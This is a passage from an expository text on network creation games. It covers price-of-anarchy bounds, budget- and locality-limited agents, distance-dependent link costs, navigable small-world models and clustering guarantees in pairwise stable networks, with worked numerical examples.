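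When α is above n, the diameter is at most on the order of (log₂ n)^2.58 × √(α/n). When α is below n^(1−ε), the bound on the price of anarchy grows as (1/ε)^3.32 as ε shrinks, compared with 3^(1/ε) for the unilateral game.

Agents can also reach these equilibria by a simple procedure. They consider one pair at a time, everyone bids what a link between the two would be worth to them, and they build or remove the link accordingly. Each change lowers the total cost of the network, so the process must eventually stop at an equilibrium. However, this may take a very long time, and agents must bid honestly on links anywhere in the network.

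### When only some links are possible

Some links are impossible in practice, because cables cannot run everywhere and some people have no way of meeting. The same 2009 paper considers agents who can build only certain permitted links, each at price α. An agent far from a large group may then have no permitted link into it, so the proof that distances are short fails at its first step. The single-path argument still works for any two agents who are permitted to link, so they can be at most about 2√α apart. It follows that if two agents would be D steps apart with every permitted link in place, their distance in an equilibrium of the unilateral game is at most of the order of D + √(αD).

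Equilibrium networks can still have much longer distances than necessary. In one example, 4,000 hubs stand in a ring, and each hub may link directly to the next. Lines of ten links, each passing through nine other agents, are also permitted between neighbouring hubs and between consecutive even-numbered hubs. This makes 58,000 agents in total. Suppose the agents have built a loop from the 2,000 lines between even-numbered hubs, with the odd-numbered hubs and remaining agents on branches off the loop. The loop has 20,000 links, so agents on opposite sides are about 10,000 steps apart. With the same total number of links, the agents could have used the direct ring of hubs and reduced the largest distance to about 2,000.

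At α = 69.6 million, the long loop is stable even if agents can share the price of a link. A shortcut from one even hub to the next takes two direct links, which meet at the odd hub between them. One of these links alone shortens distances only for agents attached to the loop near it. It saves all agents together less than 64 million, which is below α, so no group will pay for it. No agent drops a link it bought in the loop either, because that would increase its total distance by about 290 million. The agents are stuck because they decide on one link at a time and the two links are worth building only together.

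With cost sharing, the price of anarchy is at least of the order of the smaller of √(α/n) and n²/α. In the unilateral game, a buyer counts only its own savings, so similar networks are stable at lower link prices, and √(α/n) becomes α/n. This lower bound reaches the order of √n when α is n^1.5, where the known upper bound has the same order. For a million agents, √n is 1,000, so the price of anarchy is 1,000 times some constant. But when all links are possible, the unilateral sum game has a constant price of anarchy at such high link prices.

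### A fixed number of links

*On a Bounded Budget Network Creation Game* (Ehsani, Shokat Fadaee and colleagues, 2011) studies a game in which links are free, but each agent must create a fixed number of them, called its budget. Each agent chooses which others to link to, without needing their consent, to minimise either the sum of its distances to the other agents or the largest of those distances. Any agent can use a link in either direction. A network of n agents can be connected only if the budgets add up to at least n − 1.

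| Budgets | Largest diameter in the sum version | Largest diameter in the max version |
|---|---|---|
| Add up to n − 1 | order of log n | order of n |
| One link each | at most 4 | at most 7 |
| At least one link each | at most 2^O(√log n) | at least of the order of √log n |
| Any that allow a connected network | at most 2^O(√log n) | order of n |

The long networks in the max version again have three arms. Each agent in an arm owns the link to the next agent outwards, and the three agents beside the centre also own their links to it. The agents at the ends have a budget of zero, so they cannot shorten their distances. Every other agent in an arm needs its outward link to keep the rest of the arm connected. Moving that link farther along the arm doesn't help, because the farthest agents are in the other two arms. In terms of the short-distance proof, the agents who would benefit from a link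 into the middle of the network have no spare link.

In the sum version such arms are unstable, because an agent also wants to be close to the agents beyond it in its own arm. To bound the diameter of an equilibrium tree, take a longest path and group each agent off the path with the path agent where its branch begins. At least half of the path's links run in the same direction from owner to neighbor. Each of these owners could skip its neighbor and link to the next agent along the path instead. This would bring the owner one step closer to every group beyond the neighbor's and one step farther from the neighbor's group, so in equilibrium the neighbor's group must be at least as large as all the groups beyond it combined. The sizes of these neighbors' groups therefore at least double from one such link to the next, going back along the path, and the diameter can be at most about 2 log₂ n.

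Binary trees in which parents own the links to their children come close to this limit. With 1,023 agents, such a tree is an equilibrium of diameter 18. The children would like to move their links upwards, but they do not own them. In the swap game, the agent at either end of a link could move it, so the star was the only stable tree.

Giving agents more links does not always shorten distances. When everyone has exactly one link to give, equilibria in the max version have a diameter of at most 7, but for some larger budgets Ehsani and colleagues found equilibria whose diameter grows at least as fast as √log n. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which extra road capacity slows traffic. In the sum version, more links do make the network more robust. If everyone has at least k links to give, an equilibrium with a diameter above 3 stays connected after the removal of any k − 1 agents.

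Distances can be much longer if only the owner of a link can use it. According to Ehsani and colleagues, Laoutaris and colleagues studied this case with equal budgets and found that, for a fixed budget, the price of anarchy grows as √n up to logarithmic factors.

### Agents who see only their surroundings

In the models so far, every agent knows the entire network. Bilò, Gualà and colleagues (2016), in *Locality-based Network Creation Games*, call this unrealistic for large networks and study unilateral games in which an agent sees only the agents within k steps. It can link only to agents it sees, and it does not know how many others there are. It changes its links only if this would lower its cost in every network consistent with its view.

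In the max game, even a ring can have extremely long distances and be stable. Suppose a million agents form a ring, and each owns one link and sees 10 steps in both directions. Each agent then sees a line of 21 agents with itself in the middle. A new link could lower its largest visible distance by at most 9, so at a link price of 10 nobody buys one. The ring is therefore stable, with a diameter of 500,000. An agent that knew the whole network could buy one link across the ring at the same price and cut its largest distance by about 250,000.

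Agents who see only the nearby part of the network may also keep too many links. If the network has no short cycles, each agent sees only a tree, in which every link seems indispensable, so the agent never drops one, even if the network has far more links than it needs. The price of anarchy can then grow as a small power of n at any link price α, whereas with full knowledge it is at most 3 once α is above 19.

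For the sum game, Bilò, Gualà and colleagues build a long, narrow grid whose opposite edges are joined, with an extra agent in the middle of each link. An agent sees at most 4k² others and can get at most k − 1 steps closer to each, so it will not buy more links if α is at least 4k³. It also will not move a link if this would put any agent at the edge of its view farther away, since a huge number of unseen agents might lie beyond that one. The network's diameter is of order n/k.

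With a view of 5 steps and a link price of 500, the construction gives a stable network of 1,000,008 agents whose diameter is at least 83,334. If agents could see the whole network, the diameter at this price would be at most 5. The proof of that bound relies on agents buying a link whenever it brings them closer to enough others. Here an agent sees at most 100 others, and coming 4 steps closer to each of them would reduce its total distance by at most 400, which is less than the price of the link.

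If k is above 1 + 2√α, every agent in an equilibrium of the sum game sees the whole network, so the equilibria are the ordinary ones. Otherwise some agent could see another exactly k steps away, and a link between them would reduce its distances to the agents on the path by more than α in total. At α = 500, a view of 46 steps is enough, and neither result applies to views of 6 to 45 steps.

Bilò, Gualà and colleagues also simulated about 36,000 runs of the max game, in which 20 to 200 agents took turns making the best move they could see. The runs rarely fell into a cycle. Except at very low link prices, the costs of the resulting networks followed the trend the theory predicts, so a narrow view can affect costs even in networks that were not specially constructed.

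Part of the damage comes from the agents' extreme caution. *Network Creation Games: Think Global – Act Local* (Cord-Landwehr and Lenzner, 2015) studies agents with a limited view who can try out different changes and keep the best one. This lets an agent learn that a link is useful without seeing everyone it leads to. The equilibria are much closer in quality to those of the original game, although the price of anarchy is still not constant.

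## What happens when nearby agents are cheaper to reach?

In most of the games so far, every link costs the same, whichever agents it joins. But people find it easier to keep up with colleagues and neighbours than with strangers abroad, and long cables cost more than short ones. Several models therefore give each agent a fixed position and let the cost or benefit of a link depend on where the two agents are. These models explain well why agents form many local links and a few long ones, but are much less successful at explaining why some agents have far more links than others.

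### Islands

Jackson and Rogers (2005), in *The Economics of Small Worlds*, place agents on K islands with J agents on each. An island can also stand for a research field or a political camp. Both agents must agree to a link, and each pays c if they live on the same island and a larger amount, C, if they don't. As in Jackson and Wolinsky's connections model, an agent k steps away brings a benefit of δ^k, but here agents more than D steps away bring nothing.

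The main result needs two conditions:

- c < δ − δ²
- C < δ + (J − 1)δ²

Under the first condition, all agents on the same island are linked to each other. If two of them were not, they would be at least 2 steps apart, so each would gain at least δ − δ² from a link, which is more than the link costs.

The second condition keeps the islands close together. Suppose two agents on different islands are D + 2 or more steps apart. Each is then more than D steps from everyone on the other's island and gets nothing from them. A link would give each agent δ from its new neighbour and δ² from each of that neighbour's J − 1 fellow islanders, which together exceed C. Both would accept, so in a pairwise stable network no two agents are more than D + 1 steps apart, however many islands there are. In the long arms of the bilateral game, the better-placed agent refused such links because they brought it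 closer to only a few others, whereas here each agent gains access to a whole island.

For example, take ten islands of ten agents, with δ = 0.5, c = 0.1, C = 2.5 and D = 4. The two limits are 0.25 for c and 2.75 for C, so both conditions hold. In one stable network, each island has one agent with links to other islands, and nine of these agents link to the tenth, A. Each of these links brings A 0.5 + 9 × 0.25 = 2.75 and costs it 2.5, so A keeps them all. Two ordinary agents on different outer islands are 4 steps apart. A link between them would bring each only 2.06, which is less than the cost of 2.5, so they don't form it. Ordinary agents on the outer islands would gain much more from a link to A, but A would gain only 0.25, so it refuses.

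This network has a diameter of 4 and a clustering coefficient of 0.97, compared with about 0.09 in a random network with as many links, so it is a small world in the stronger sense. The short distances don't depend on the cutoff D. Without it, two agents on different islands who are d steps apart would each gain at least 2.75 − 19/2^d from a link. This gain exceeds 2.5 once d reaches 7, so the diameter is at most 6 for any number of islands.

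The general guarantee on clustering is weaker. Jackson and Rogers derive a lower bound of (J − 1)(J − 2)/(J²K²) from the fact that an agent's neighbours on its own island are all linked to one another. In the example this bound is 0.007, which is less than the random network's clustering. If no agent has more than one link to any one other island, the bound rises to 0.235.

The triangles also depend on very cheap local links. If c lies between δ − δ² and δ, and C is below δ + (J − 1)δ^D, the diameter is still at most 2D, but triangles may be absent. Triangles also require benefits to fade noticeably with distance. When benefits fade only negligibly, as in a related model by Galeotti and colleagues, equilibrium networks have no spare links and therefore no triangles. The model assumes groups with very cheap internal links, so their density is unsurprising. It is more informative that self-interested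 agents also build the few expensive links that connect the groups.

The degree distribution is unrealistic. In the example, 90 agents have nine links, nine have ten, and A has 18. Every agent is linked to everyone else on its island, so none has fewer than J − 1 links, whereas under a power law most agents have few. Islands of different sizes would spread the degrees out, but the spread would come from the assumed sizes. Jackson and Rogers call their networks "much too regular" to resemble real ones. They note that little in the model determines who forms the links between islands, and suggest adding randomness in whom agents meet.

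### A price that rises with distance

*A Small World Threshold for Economic Network Formation* (Even-Dar and Kearns, 2006) replaces the two link prices of the islands model with a price that rises smoothly with distance. The n agents are on a square grid with √n agents on each side. Links between grid neighbours are free. An agent can buy a link to anyone else at a price of d^b, where d is the grid distance (horizontal plus vertical steps) and b is a fixed exponent. The formal model also multiplies prices by a constant, which is 1 in the examples below. The other rules are those of the unilateral sum game.

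| Exponent b | Diameter of every Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below 1 | at most 5 on large grids |
| from 1 to just below 2 | at most a constant that depends on b |
| exactly 2 | at most 2^O(√log n) |
| above 2 | at least of the order of (√n)^((b − 2)/(b + 1)) |

The threshold is at b = 2 because a link across the whole grid costs about n^(b/2), while coming one step closer to everyone is worth about n. The longest links therefore cost much less than n when b is below 2 and much more when b is above 2. At b = 2 they cost about n, and the upper bound has the same form as the classical game's bound for α near n.

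The proof for b below 2 again uses the growth of neighbourhoods, but the free links provide the first neighbourhood. Take a million agents on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid with b = 1.5, and let u be an agent at the centre.

- Along free links, 25 agents are within 3 steps of u, counting u itself. An agent more than 10 steps from u could buy a link to u and come at least 4 steps closer to each of them, saving at least 100. A link over a grid distance of 21 costs only 96, so everyone within that grid distance must already be within 10 steps of u. There are 925 such agents.
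- An agent more than 30 steps from u would come at least 10 steps closer to each of these 925, saving at least 9,250. This is enough to pay for a link over a grid distance of 440, so everyone within that grid distance is within 30 steps of u. There are 388,081 such agents.
- An agent more than 61 steps from u would come at least 1 step closer to each of these, while even the longest link to u costs only about 31,600. So everyone is within 61 steps of u.

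The diameter is therefore at most 122, compared with 1,998 with only the free links. In the general proof, each repetition raises the grid distance covered in a given number of steps to a higher power, so the same fixed number of steps is enough for a grid of any size.

Above the threshold, long links are too expensive for the diameter to stay small. Suppose an equilibrium has diameter D and its longest link spans a grid distance of ℓ. Crossing the grid takes at least about 2√n/ℓ steps, so D is at least that large. Removing one link at most doubles the diameter of a network that stays connected, so the longest link shortens its buyer's distance to each of the n agents by less than 2D. In equilibrium, its price ℓ^b is therefore at most 2Dn. The first inequality means that a small D requires a large ℓ, but the second limits ℓ when D is small, so combining them gives the lower bound in the table.

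This bound grows slowly. At b = 3, it is about 8 for a million agents and 45 for a trillion, so the theorem doesn't show that distances are long in a network of a million agents. Even-Dar and Kearns also simulated 10,000 agents who considered adding or dropping one link at a time. The diameter quickly fell below 10 with exponents of 1 and 2, but stayed considerably higher with 3 and 4.

The theorems cover only distances. The free links form squares, which contain no triangles, and the theorems don't require the bought links to create any. In higher dimensions, the threshold equals the dimension of the grid.

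### Short paths that people can find

A short path is of little use to someone who cannot find it. In an experiment that Stanley Milgram published in 1967, people had to get a letter to a stranger by passing it through acquaintances. The chains averaged about six steps, even though nobody in them had a map of the whole network. *A Game Theoretic Model for the Formation of Navigable Small-World Networks* (Yang and Chen, 2014) starts from Jon Kleinberg's explanation of how people can find short paths without such a map.

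In Kleinberg's model, agents stand on a grid and know their grid neighbours. Each also has a few random long-range contacts. The probability of choosing a particular agent at grid distance d is proportional to d^(−r), so a higher r tends to make these contacts closer. Messages travel by greedy routing, in which each holder passes the message to the contact closest to the target on the grid. In two dimensions, this takes on the order of (log n)² steps when r is exactly 2. For any other r, the number of steps grows like a power of n. In general, greedy routing is this fast only when r equals the dimension of the grid.

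The number of agents at distances between d and 2d grows like d². With r = 2, the probability of choosing any one of them falls like 1/d², so a contact is about equally likely to be 1 to 2, 2 to 4 or 4 to 8 steps away, and so on. The holder therefore has a fair chance of knowing someone who will roughly halve the remaining distance, however large it is. When r is smaller, short paths exist but the long links rarely lead near the target, and when r is larger, there are too few long links.

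Measured networks come close to this condition. Because people are spread unevenly, researchers estimate an effective dimension from how fast the number of people within a given distance grows as that distance increases. For about 500,000 American users of the blogging site LiveJournal, this dimension is about 0.8 and r is 1.2. In Renren, a Chinese social network, Yang and Chen found values of about 1 and 0.9. No one in these networks is trying to meet the condition, even though it requires a precise value of r.

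Wanting short greedy routes doesn't explain this. In an earlier paper, Gulyás and colleagues proved that an agent on a line gets the shortest routes by choosing contacts uniformly at random (r = 0). Yang and Chen's simulations gave the same result on a two-dimensional grid. An agent reaches others fastest by spreading its own links evenly, even though this makes the network as a whole harder to navigate.

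### Reach and reciprocity

In Yang and Chen's game, each agent chooses its own r. Agents want distant contacts, who may offer new information, and they want those contacts to link back, because mutual ties last longer. An agent's payoff is the average grid distance to its contacts, raised to a positive power that may differ between agents, times the probability that a contact links back.

The table below shows the choice for one agent among a million on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, when everyone else uses r = 2. Each agent has one long-range link, the power is 1, and opposite edges of the grid are joined.

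| The agent's r | Average distance of its contact | Chance that the contact links back | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.0001% | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 361 | 0.008% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 98 | 0.6% | 0.58 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.3% | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 3.0% | 0.04 |

Moving from r = 2 to r = 1 makes the contact nearly four times as distant but about 70 times less likely to link back. Moving to r = 3 instead makes a returned link about four times as likely but cuts the distance by a factor of more than 20. In general, an agent that moves away from r = 2 gains at most a factor of about log n in either distance or the chance of a returned link, and loses a factor that grows as a power of n in the other. On large grids this loss outweighs any difference in how much agents value distance.

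Yang and Chen prove that sufficiently large grids have only two Nash equilibria. In one, everyone's r equals the dimension of the grid, which is Kleinberg's condition. In the other, everyone uses r = 0. When everyone else uses r = 0, an agent's chance of a returned link is the same whatever r it chooses, so it maximises distance.

The second equilibrium is fragile because two grid neighbours who switch together to Kleinberg's value both gain, as they become much more likely to link to each other. No group of any size can gain by leaving the first equilibrium. In simulations with 10,000 agents, Yang and Chen gave random values of r to 1% of the agents in the second equilibrium. In all 100 trials, the whole population moved to the first equilibrium within 12 rounds. Unlike in the classical games, there is therefore a good reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another.

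They also ran the game on the home towns of 10,000 Renren users. The average r settled at 0.85, close to the measured 0.9, although the theorems don't cover such uneven populations.

However, agents choose only r, and the family of distributions they choose from already includes Kleinberg's, so the model explains the value of r but not why links follow a power of distance. The result also depends on the payoff. Agents value distance for its own sake, and because the payoff multiplies the two aims, neglecting either greatly lowers it. When Yang and Chen instead combined route length with a penalty for long links, the best r varied with the size of that penalty. The model also gives all agents the same number of long-range links, so it cannot explain hubs.

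### Navigation on the hyperbolic plane

*Navigable networks as Nash equilibria of navigation games* (Gulyás, Bíró and colleagues, 2015) studies a game whose equilibria do have hubs. Each agent wants to be able to reach every other agent by greedy routing, with as few links as possible. Its cost is 1 per link, or infinite if it cannot reach someone. The length of the route doesn't matter.

For every target, an agent needs a neighbour closer to the target than itself. It can then pass a message to that neighbour, which can do the same. If u is the agent closest to v, no other agent can bring a message from u nearer to v, so u must link to v directly. An agent's best choice of links depends only on the agents' positions, not on what others do, and every equilibrium has the lowest possible number of links.

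The agents lie at random points in a disc in the hyperbolic plane, a curved space in which the area of a disc grows exponentially with its radius. This puts almost all agents near the rim, and the shortest line between two of them usually bends towards the centre. An agent near the centre is the closest agent to many others, so it needs many links.

When the agents are spread evenly, an agent at distance x from the rim has on the order of e^(x/2) links, and the share of agents at least that far in is about e^(−x). An agent with about k links is therefore about 2 ln k from the rim, so about 1/k² of the agents have k links or more. The share with exactly k links then falls as k^(−3), a power law. The clustering coefficient is about 0.45, whatever the size of the network. Placing more agents near the centre brings the exponent closer to −2 and raises the clustering.

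Gulyás and colleagues compared a simulated equilibrium with three measured networks: the Internet, the metabolism of the bacterium *E. coli*, and a network of English words.

| Network | Nodes | Links per node | Clustering | Average distance | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 23,748 | 4.9 | 0.61 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Metabolism | 602 | 8.3 | 0.55 | 3.2 | 6 |
| English words | 4,065 | 19.0 | 0.45 | 2.4 | 6 |
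| Equilibrium | 5,000 | 3.2 | 0.60 | 3.9 | 10 |

The equilibrium has few links because it contains only those needed for navigation. Its other values are similar to the Internet's, but the simulation used a density of agents that gives an exponent of −2, roughly the same as in the measured networks. None of the three is a social network.

Gulyás and colleagues consider such statistical similarities insufficient, so they also compared individual links. They estimated hidden positions for the nodes of real networks, worked out the equilibrium for those positions, and checked which of its links exist in the real network. In some networks more than 90% do, far more than in randomised versions. Some agreement is expected where an algorithm infers the positions from the network's own links. They present the equilibria as the navigational skeletons of real networks, not as models of how those networks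 arose.

### Positions or choices?

Bilò and colleagues object that the power law and the clustering come mainly from the agents' random positions in the hyperbolic plane, not from their strategies. In hyperbolic random graphs, points are scattered in much the same way, and any two that are close enough are linked. These networks have short distances, high clustering and power-law degrees even though no agents choose the links.

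*Greedy Routing Reachability Games* (Lenzner and Machaira, 2026) offers one test of the objection, because it keeps the agents' aim but assumes nothing about their positions. In the ordinary plane, no agent needs more than six links. It can divide the plane around itself into six equal sectors and link to the nearest agent in each. Six links are enough because each of these neighbours is closer to the other agents in its sector than the linking agent is. An agent may receive more links from others, but none has a reason to build many, unlike agents near the centre of the hyperbolic disc.

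On a square grid, every agent must link to its four nearest neighbours, because no other agent is closer to them than it is. These four links are enough to route a message anywhere, so the only equilibrium is the grid itself. With a million agents, the grid has a diameter of 1,998, no triangles and no agent with more than four neighbours. The same incentive therefore produces all three properties of real networks in one set of positions and none of them in another, which strongly supports the objection.

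When both ends can use a link, whoever built it, each agent's best choice depends on what others have built. Lenzner and Machaira show that selfish agents in the plane may then build too many links. In their example, agents form close pairs. The best network needs four links per pair, because each link between pairs helps both of its ends. In one equilibrium, each link between pairs helps only the agent that built it, and the network has seven links per pair. That is 1.75 times the minimum, and no equilibrium in the plane has more than 1.8 times the minimum. Lenzner and Machaira leave open whether an exact equilibrium always exists in this version, but they give an efficient way to find networks in which no agent could save more than two links.

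## What happens when friends of friends are cheaper to reach?

Models that place agents on islands or grids fix in advance who is close to whom. Among people, closeness also depends on the network itself, because many friendships begin when a common friend introduces two people. A game can produce the resulting triangles either because agents value them for their own sake or because the links that complete them cost less.

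Brautbar and Kearns, in *A Clustering Coefficient Network Formation Game*, reward agents directly for forming triangles. Each agent's payoff is its own clustering coefficient minus α for each link it buys, and it can buy links without anyone's consent. The best outcome is a set of isolated triangles in which everyone buys one link and gets 1 − α. If α is below 1/2, every equilibrium, except degenerate ones such as the empty network, has average clustering above a level that depends on α but not on the number of agents, n.

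The game produces clustering only because the payoff rewards it, and the payoff does not reward an agent for reaching anyone else. Equilibria can be disconnected, and connected ones can have small or large diameters. Popular agents also get low payoffs. At α = 0.1, an agent with 301 links gets less than 0.1, compared with 0.9 for an agent in an isolated triangle. The agents who bought those links have fewer than 30 links each, so few pairs of the popular agent's neighbours can be linked.

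### A link cost that depends on the network

In the social network creation game of Bilò and colleagues, agents want what they want in the classical games, which is to be close to everyone at low cost. Both ends must agree to a link, as in the game of Corbo and Parkes, but the cost of a link varies. If two linked agents would be d steps apart without their link, the link costs σ(d) and each end pays half. The cost of agent i is therefore

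½ × (total cost of i's links) + (sum of i's distances to all other agents).

The function σ can be any increasing convex function with σ(0) = 0. Convexity makes the cost rise at least in proportion to the distance, so σ(3) is at least 1.5σ(2) and σ(4) is at least 2σ(2). Links in triangles cost the least, σ(2), and bridges, whose removal would split the network in two, cost the most, σ(n).

The cost of a link can change even if the two agents it connects do nothing. When two friends acquire a common friend, the cost of maintaining their own friendship falls. The equilibrium concept is again pairwise stability, in which agents add or drop one link at a time.

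### The fan

With seven agents and σ(x) = x², a link in a triangle costs 4 and a bridge costs 49. A star is then unstable, because two leaves gain by linking to each other. Every link in a star is a bridge, so each leaf starts with a cost of 24.5, half that of one bridge. The new link forms a triangle with the centre, which cuts each leaf's cost to 4, half that of two triangle links, and brings the two leaves a step closer to each other.

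If all six leaves pair up in this way, the network becomes a fan, a set of triangles that share one agent. The fan is pairwise stable. An agent that drops a link saves 2, but its other link in the same triangle becomes a bridge, which adds 22.5 to its costs. A new link between two outer agents would cost each of them 2 and save each of them 1.

| Seven agents, σ(x) = x² | Links | Cost of links | Sum of distances | Total cost | Clustering | Pairwise stable? |
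|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 6 | 294 | 72 | 366 | 0 | no |
| Fan | 9 | 36 | 66 | 102 | 0.89 | yes |
| Complete network | 21 | 84 | 42 | 126 | 1 | no |

The fan's outer agents each have two neighbours, who are linked to each other, so their clustering coefficient is 1. The centre has six neighbours, and 3 of the 15 pairs among them are linked, so its coefficient is 1/5. The average over all seven agents is 6.2/7, or about 0.89, and it approaches 1 as the fan grows.

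The fan is also the social optimum whenever σ(2) is above 2. In a network with m links, each link costs at least σ(2), so the total cost is at least

(σ(2) − 2)m + 2n(n − 1).

This is the bound from the classical game with σ(2) in place of α, and it favours networks with few links. The star was best in the classical game, but it has no triangles. A connected network whose links all lie in triangles needs at least 3(n − 1)/2 links, because each further triangle adds at most two new agents, and adding two takes three links. With an odd number of agents, the fan has exactly this many links, and no two of its agents are more than 2 steps apart. A network with some links outside triangles can have fewer links, but each of those links costs at least 1.5 times as much as a link in a triangle, and Bilò and colleagues show that this extra cost cancels the saving.

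When σ(2) is below 2, a link that closes a triangle costs each end less than the 1 it saves in distance, so the complete network is both the optimum and the only stable network.

### At most one expensive link each

In a stable network, no agent can have two links that each cost 2σ(2) or more. Suppose that v has two such links, to u and w. Then u and w are not linked to each other, since otherwise both of v's links would lie in a triangle and cost σ(2). If u and w link up, the three agents form a triangle and each link costs σ(2). Agent u was paying at least σ(2) for its half of the link to v, and it now pays σ(2) in total for its halves of two links. It is therefore one step closer to w at no extra cost. The same is true of w, so both agree to the link, and the original network was not stable.

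Because σ(4) is at least 2σ(2), an agent can have at most one link whose ends would be four or more steps apart without it. If σ(3) is also at least 2σ(2), all but at most one of an agent's links lie in triangles. The second condition holds for σ(x) = x^p when p is at least about 1.71. For example, when σ(x) = x², σ(3) is 9 and 2σ(2) is 8.

Bridges are even rarer, and a stable network has at most three. A part of the network without bridges has two separate routes between any two of its agents, which limits its diameter for a given number of agents. Bilò and colleagues use this to show that among any four bridges, two have ends at most n/2 − 2 steps apart. If the agents at the other ends of these two bridges link to each other, the new link closes a cycle, and neither bridge is a bridge any more. Each of these agents used to pay σ(n)/2 for its bridge. It now pays half the cost of two links,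 each costing at most σ(n/2). By convexity, this is no more than it paid before. Both agents therefore gain from the new link, because it brings them closer together at no extra cost, so a network with four bridges is not stable.

An agent with only one link is at the end of a bridge. A stable network of any size therefore has at most three such agents, whereas in the classical star every agent except the center has only one link.

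### The damage one bridge can do

With an even number of agents, the fan leaves one outer agent without a partner. In the optimal network, this agent links to the centre and to one of the paired agents. The paired agent drops its link to the unpaired agent whenever σ(2) is above 2, because doing so saves σ(2)/2 and lengthens one distance by 1. The unpaired agent is then attached to the centre by a bridge, and the network is stable.

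The bridge can cost more than everything else put together. With 1,000 agents and σ(x) = x³, it costs a billion, and the total cost is 499 times the optimum. If the odd agent linked to any other outer agent, the cost of the bridge would fall to 8, and the odd agent and the centre would each save almost 500 million. But the new link would cost the other outer agent 4 and save it only 1, so that agent refuses, and under the rules no one can compensate it.

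Bilò and colleagues show that in stable networks without bridges, the price of anarchy is at most of the order of σ(2) or n, whichever is smaller. Bridges can add a term of the order of

σ(n) / (n × max(σ(2), n)).

Both bounds are the best possible up to constant factors. Among links that are not bridges, most cost σ(2), and at most n/2 are expensive because no two expensive links share an agent. Each expensive link costs at most on the order of nσ(2).

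For σ(x) = x², bridges add at most 1.5 to the price of anarchy in a large network, because three bridges cost about 3n² and the fan costs about 2n². For σ(x) = x³, the amount they add grows in proportion to n.

Better stable networks also exist for even n. Bilò and colleagues link four hubs to one another and divide the remaining agents into triangles, each attached to one hub. With 1,000 agents and σ(x) = x³, this network costs about 1.37 times the optimum.

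A cost of σ(n) implies that maintaining a friendship becomes more expensive as the population grows, and it is hard to see why it should. Bilò and colleagues interpret the high cost of bridges as an incentive towards robust networks. Their proofs also rely heavily on this cost, because it stops agents in the fan from breaking up their triangles.

### How long can the distances be?

Suppose the two agents farthest apart in a stable network are D steps from each other, and take a shortest path between them. The middle agent's two neighbours on this path are 2 steps apart, so a link between them would cost each σ(2)/2. It would bring each one step closer to everyone on the other's half of the path, saving each at least D/2, rounded down. In a stable network, these two savings cannot both exceed σ(2)/2.

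Bilò and colleagues conclude that the diameter is at most σ(2) + 2, and Melnichenko (2022), in *Selfish Creation of Realistic Networks*, lowers this bound to σ(2) + 1. For σ(x) = x², the bounds are 6 and 5, however many agents there are. On a path of 6 links, the two agents joined by the new link would each save 3 and pay 2. On a path of 5 links, one of them would save only 2, so that agent has no reason to agree.

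Bilò and colleagues construct long stable networks by joining several legs at a centre, as in the long networks of the classical bilateral game, but each leg is a chain of triangles. Neighbouring triangles share one agent, and the first triangle in each leg contains the centre. A leg of four triangles adds eight agents, so four such legs and the centre form a network of 33 agents. The far ends of two legs are 8 steps apart.

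This network is pairwise stable for every σ with σ(2) = 32. Dropping a link would turn the agent's other link in the same triangle into a bridge. Suppose two agents d steps apart consider a new link, and let u be the one closer to the centre, or either one if they are equally close. As in the classical network, the link brings u closer only to agents in the other agent's leg. That leg has eight agents, and each comes at most d − 1 steps closer, so u saves at most 8(d − 1). By convexity, u's half of the link costs at least 8d, so u refuses.

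The diameter is 8, while the upper bound is 34, or 33 with Melnichenko's improvement. In general, the legs can have σ(2)/8 triangles, rounded up, so the largest possible diameter is proportional to σ(2). Some cost functions allow longer legs. If σ(x) = 8x², for example, σ(2) is still 32, but u's half of a link costs 4d². With eight triangles in each leg, u saves at most 16(d − 1), which is never more than 4d². The network is therefore stable with a diameter of 16, about half the upper bound.

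Making friends of friends cheap to reach does not by itself shorten distances. When σ(2) is 32, a link between friends of friends costs each of them 16. In the classical bilateral game at α = 16, a link between two agents 9 steps apart would also cost each of them 16 but reduce each one's total distance to others by at least 20, so no stable network in that game has a diameter above 8. In the social network creation game, the long links that would shorten distances cost each agent more than 16, and a stable network can have a diameter of 16.

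The diameter is therefore small only if σ(2) is small, and the theory treats σ(2) as given. For example, a network of 6,001 agents, made of three legs of 1,000 triangles each, has a diameter of 2,000 and is stable when σ(2) is 8,000. At that value, closing a triangle costs each end as much as two thirds of a step of average distance. If σ(2) stays fixed while n grows, the theorem gives a constant bound on the diameter, which is stronger than a small world requires. Bilò and colleagues make σ(2) proportional to log n in their simulations, so the bound grows logarithmically because of that choice and not because of the agents' behaviour.

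Under other assumptions, the bound on the diameter does not depend on the link price. *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (De la Haye, Lenzner and colleagues, 2025) studies a unilateral game in which an agent wants as many others as possible within two steps and is indifferent to everyone farther away. It proves that connected Nash equilibrium networks have a diameter of at most 3. The price does not matter because if one agent finds a link to x worth buying, so would any agent more than three steps from x. The first agent's link brings at most x and x's neighbours within two steps, and the distant agent would gain all of these plus the first agent. These networks have smaller diameters than those in many games where agents want to be close to everyone.

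### How much clustering does stability guarantee?

Suppose again that σ(3) is at least 2σ(2), and consider an agent with k links, where k is at least 2. At least k − 1 of these links lie in triangles, which means that at least k − 1 of the agent's neighbours are each linked to another of its neighbours. One link between neighbours can account for two of them, so there must be at least (k − 1)/2 such links. The agent's neighbours form k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so its clustering coefficient is at least

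((k − 1)/2) / (k(k − 1)/2) = 1/k.

An agent with two links always has a clustering coefficient of 1, because a triangle through either link must contain both neighbours. For an agent with 100 links, the coefficient is only guaranteed to be at least about 0.01, because only 50 of its 4,950 pairs of neighbours need to be linked.

If agents have K links on average, then the average of 1/k, where k is an agent's number of links, is at least 1/K. Average clustering in a stable network is thus at least 1/K, minus a correction of at most 3/n for the agents with a single link. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Affiliation Networks*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010) also find a lower bound of 1/K, on the equilibrium clustering coefficient of a very different game. Their agents organise events at a cost that grows with the number of guests, and become linked by meeting at events.

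This result is strong for a sparse network. The clustering coefficient of a random network is about K/n, which is 0.00001 for a million agents with 10 links each, while stability guarantees almost 0.1. Stable networks of this kind with short distances are small worlds in the stronger sense. Classical games give such a guarantee only when link costs are so low that every agent is linked to every other.

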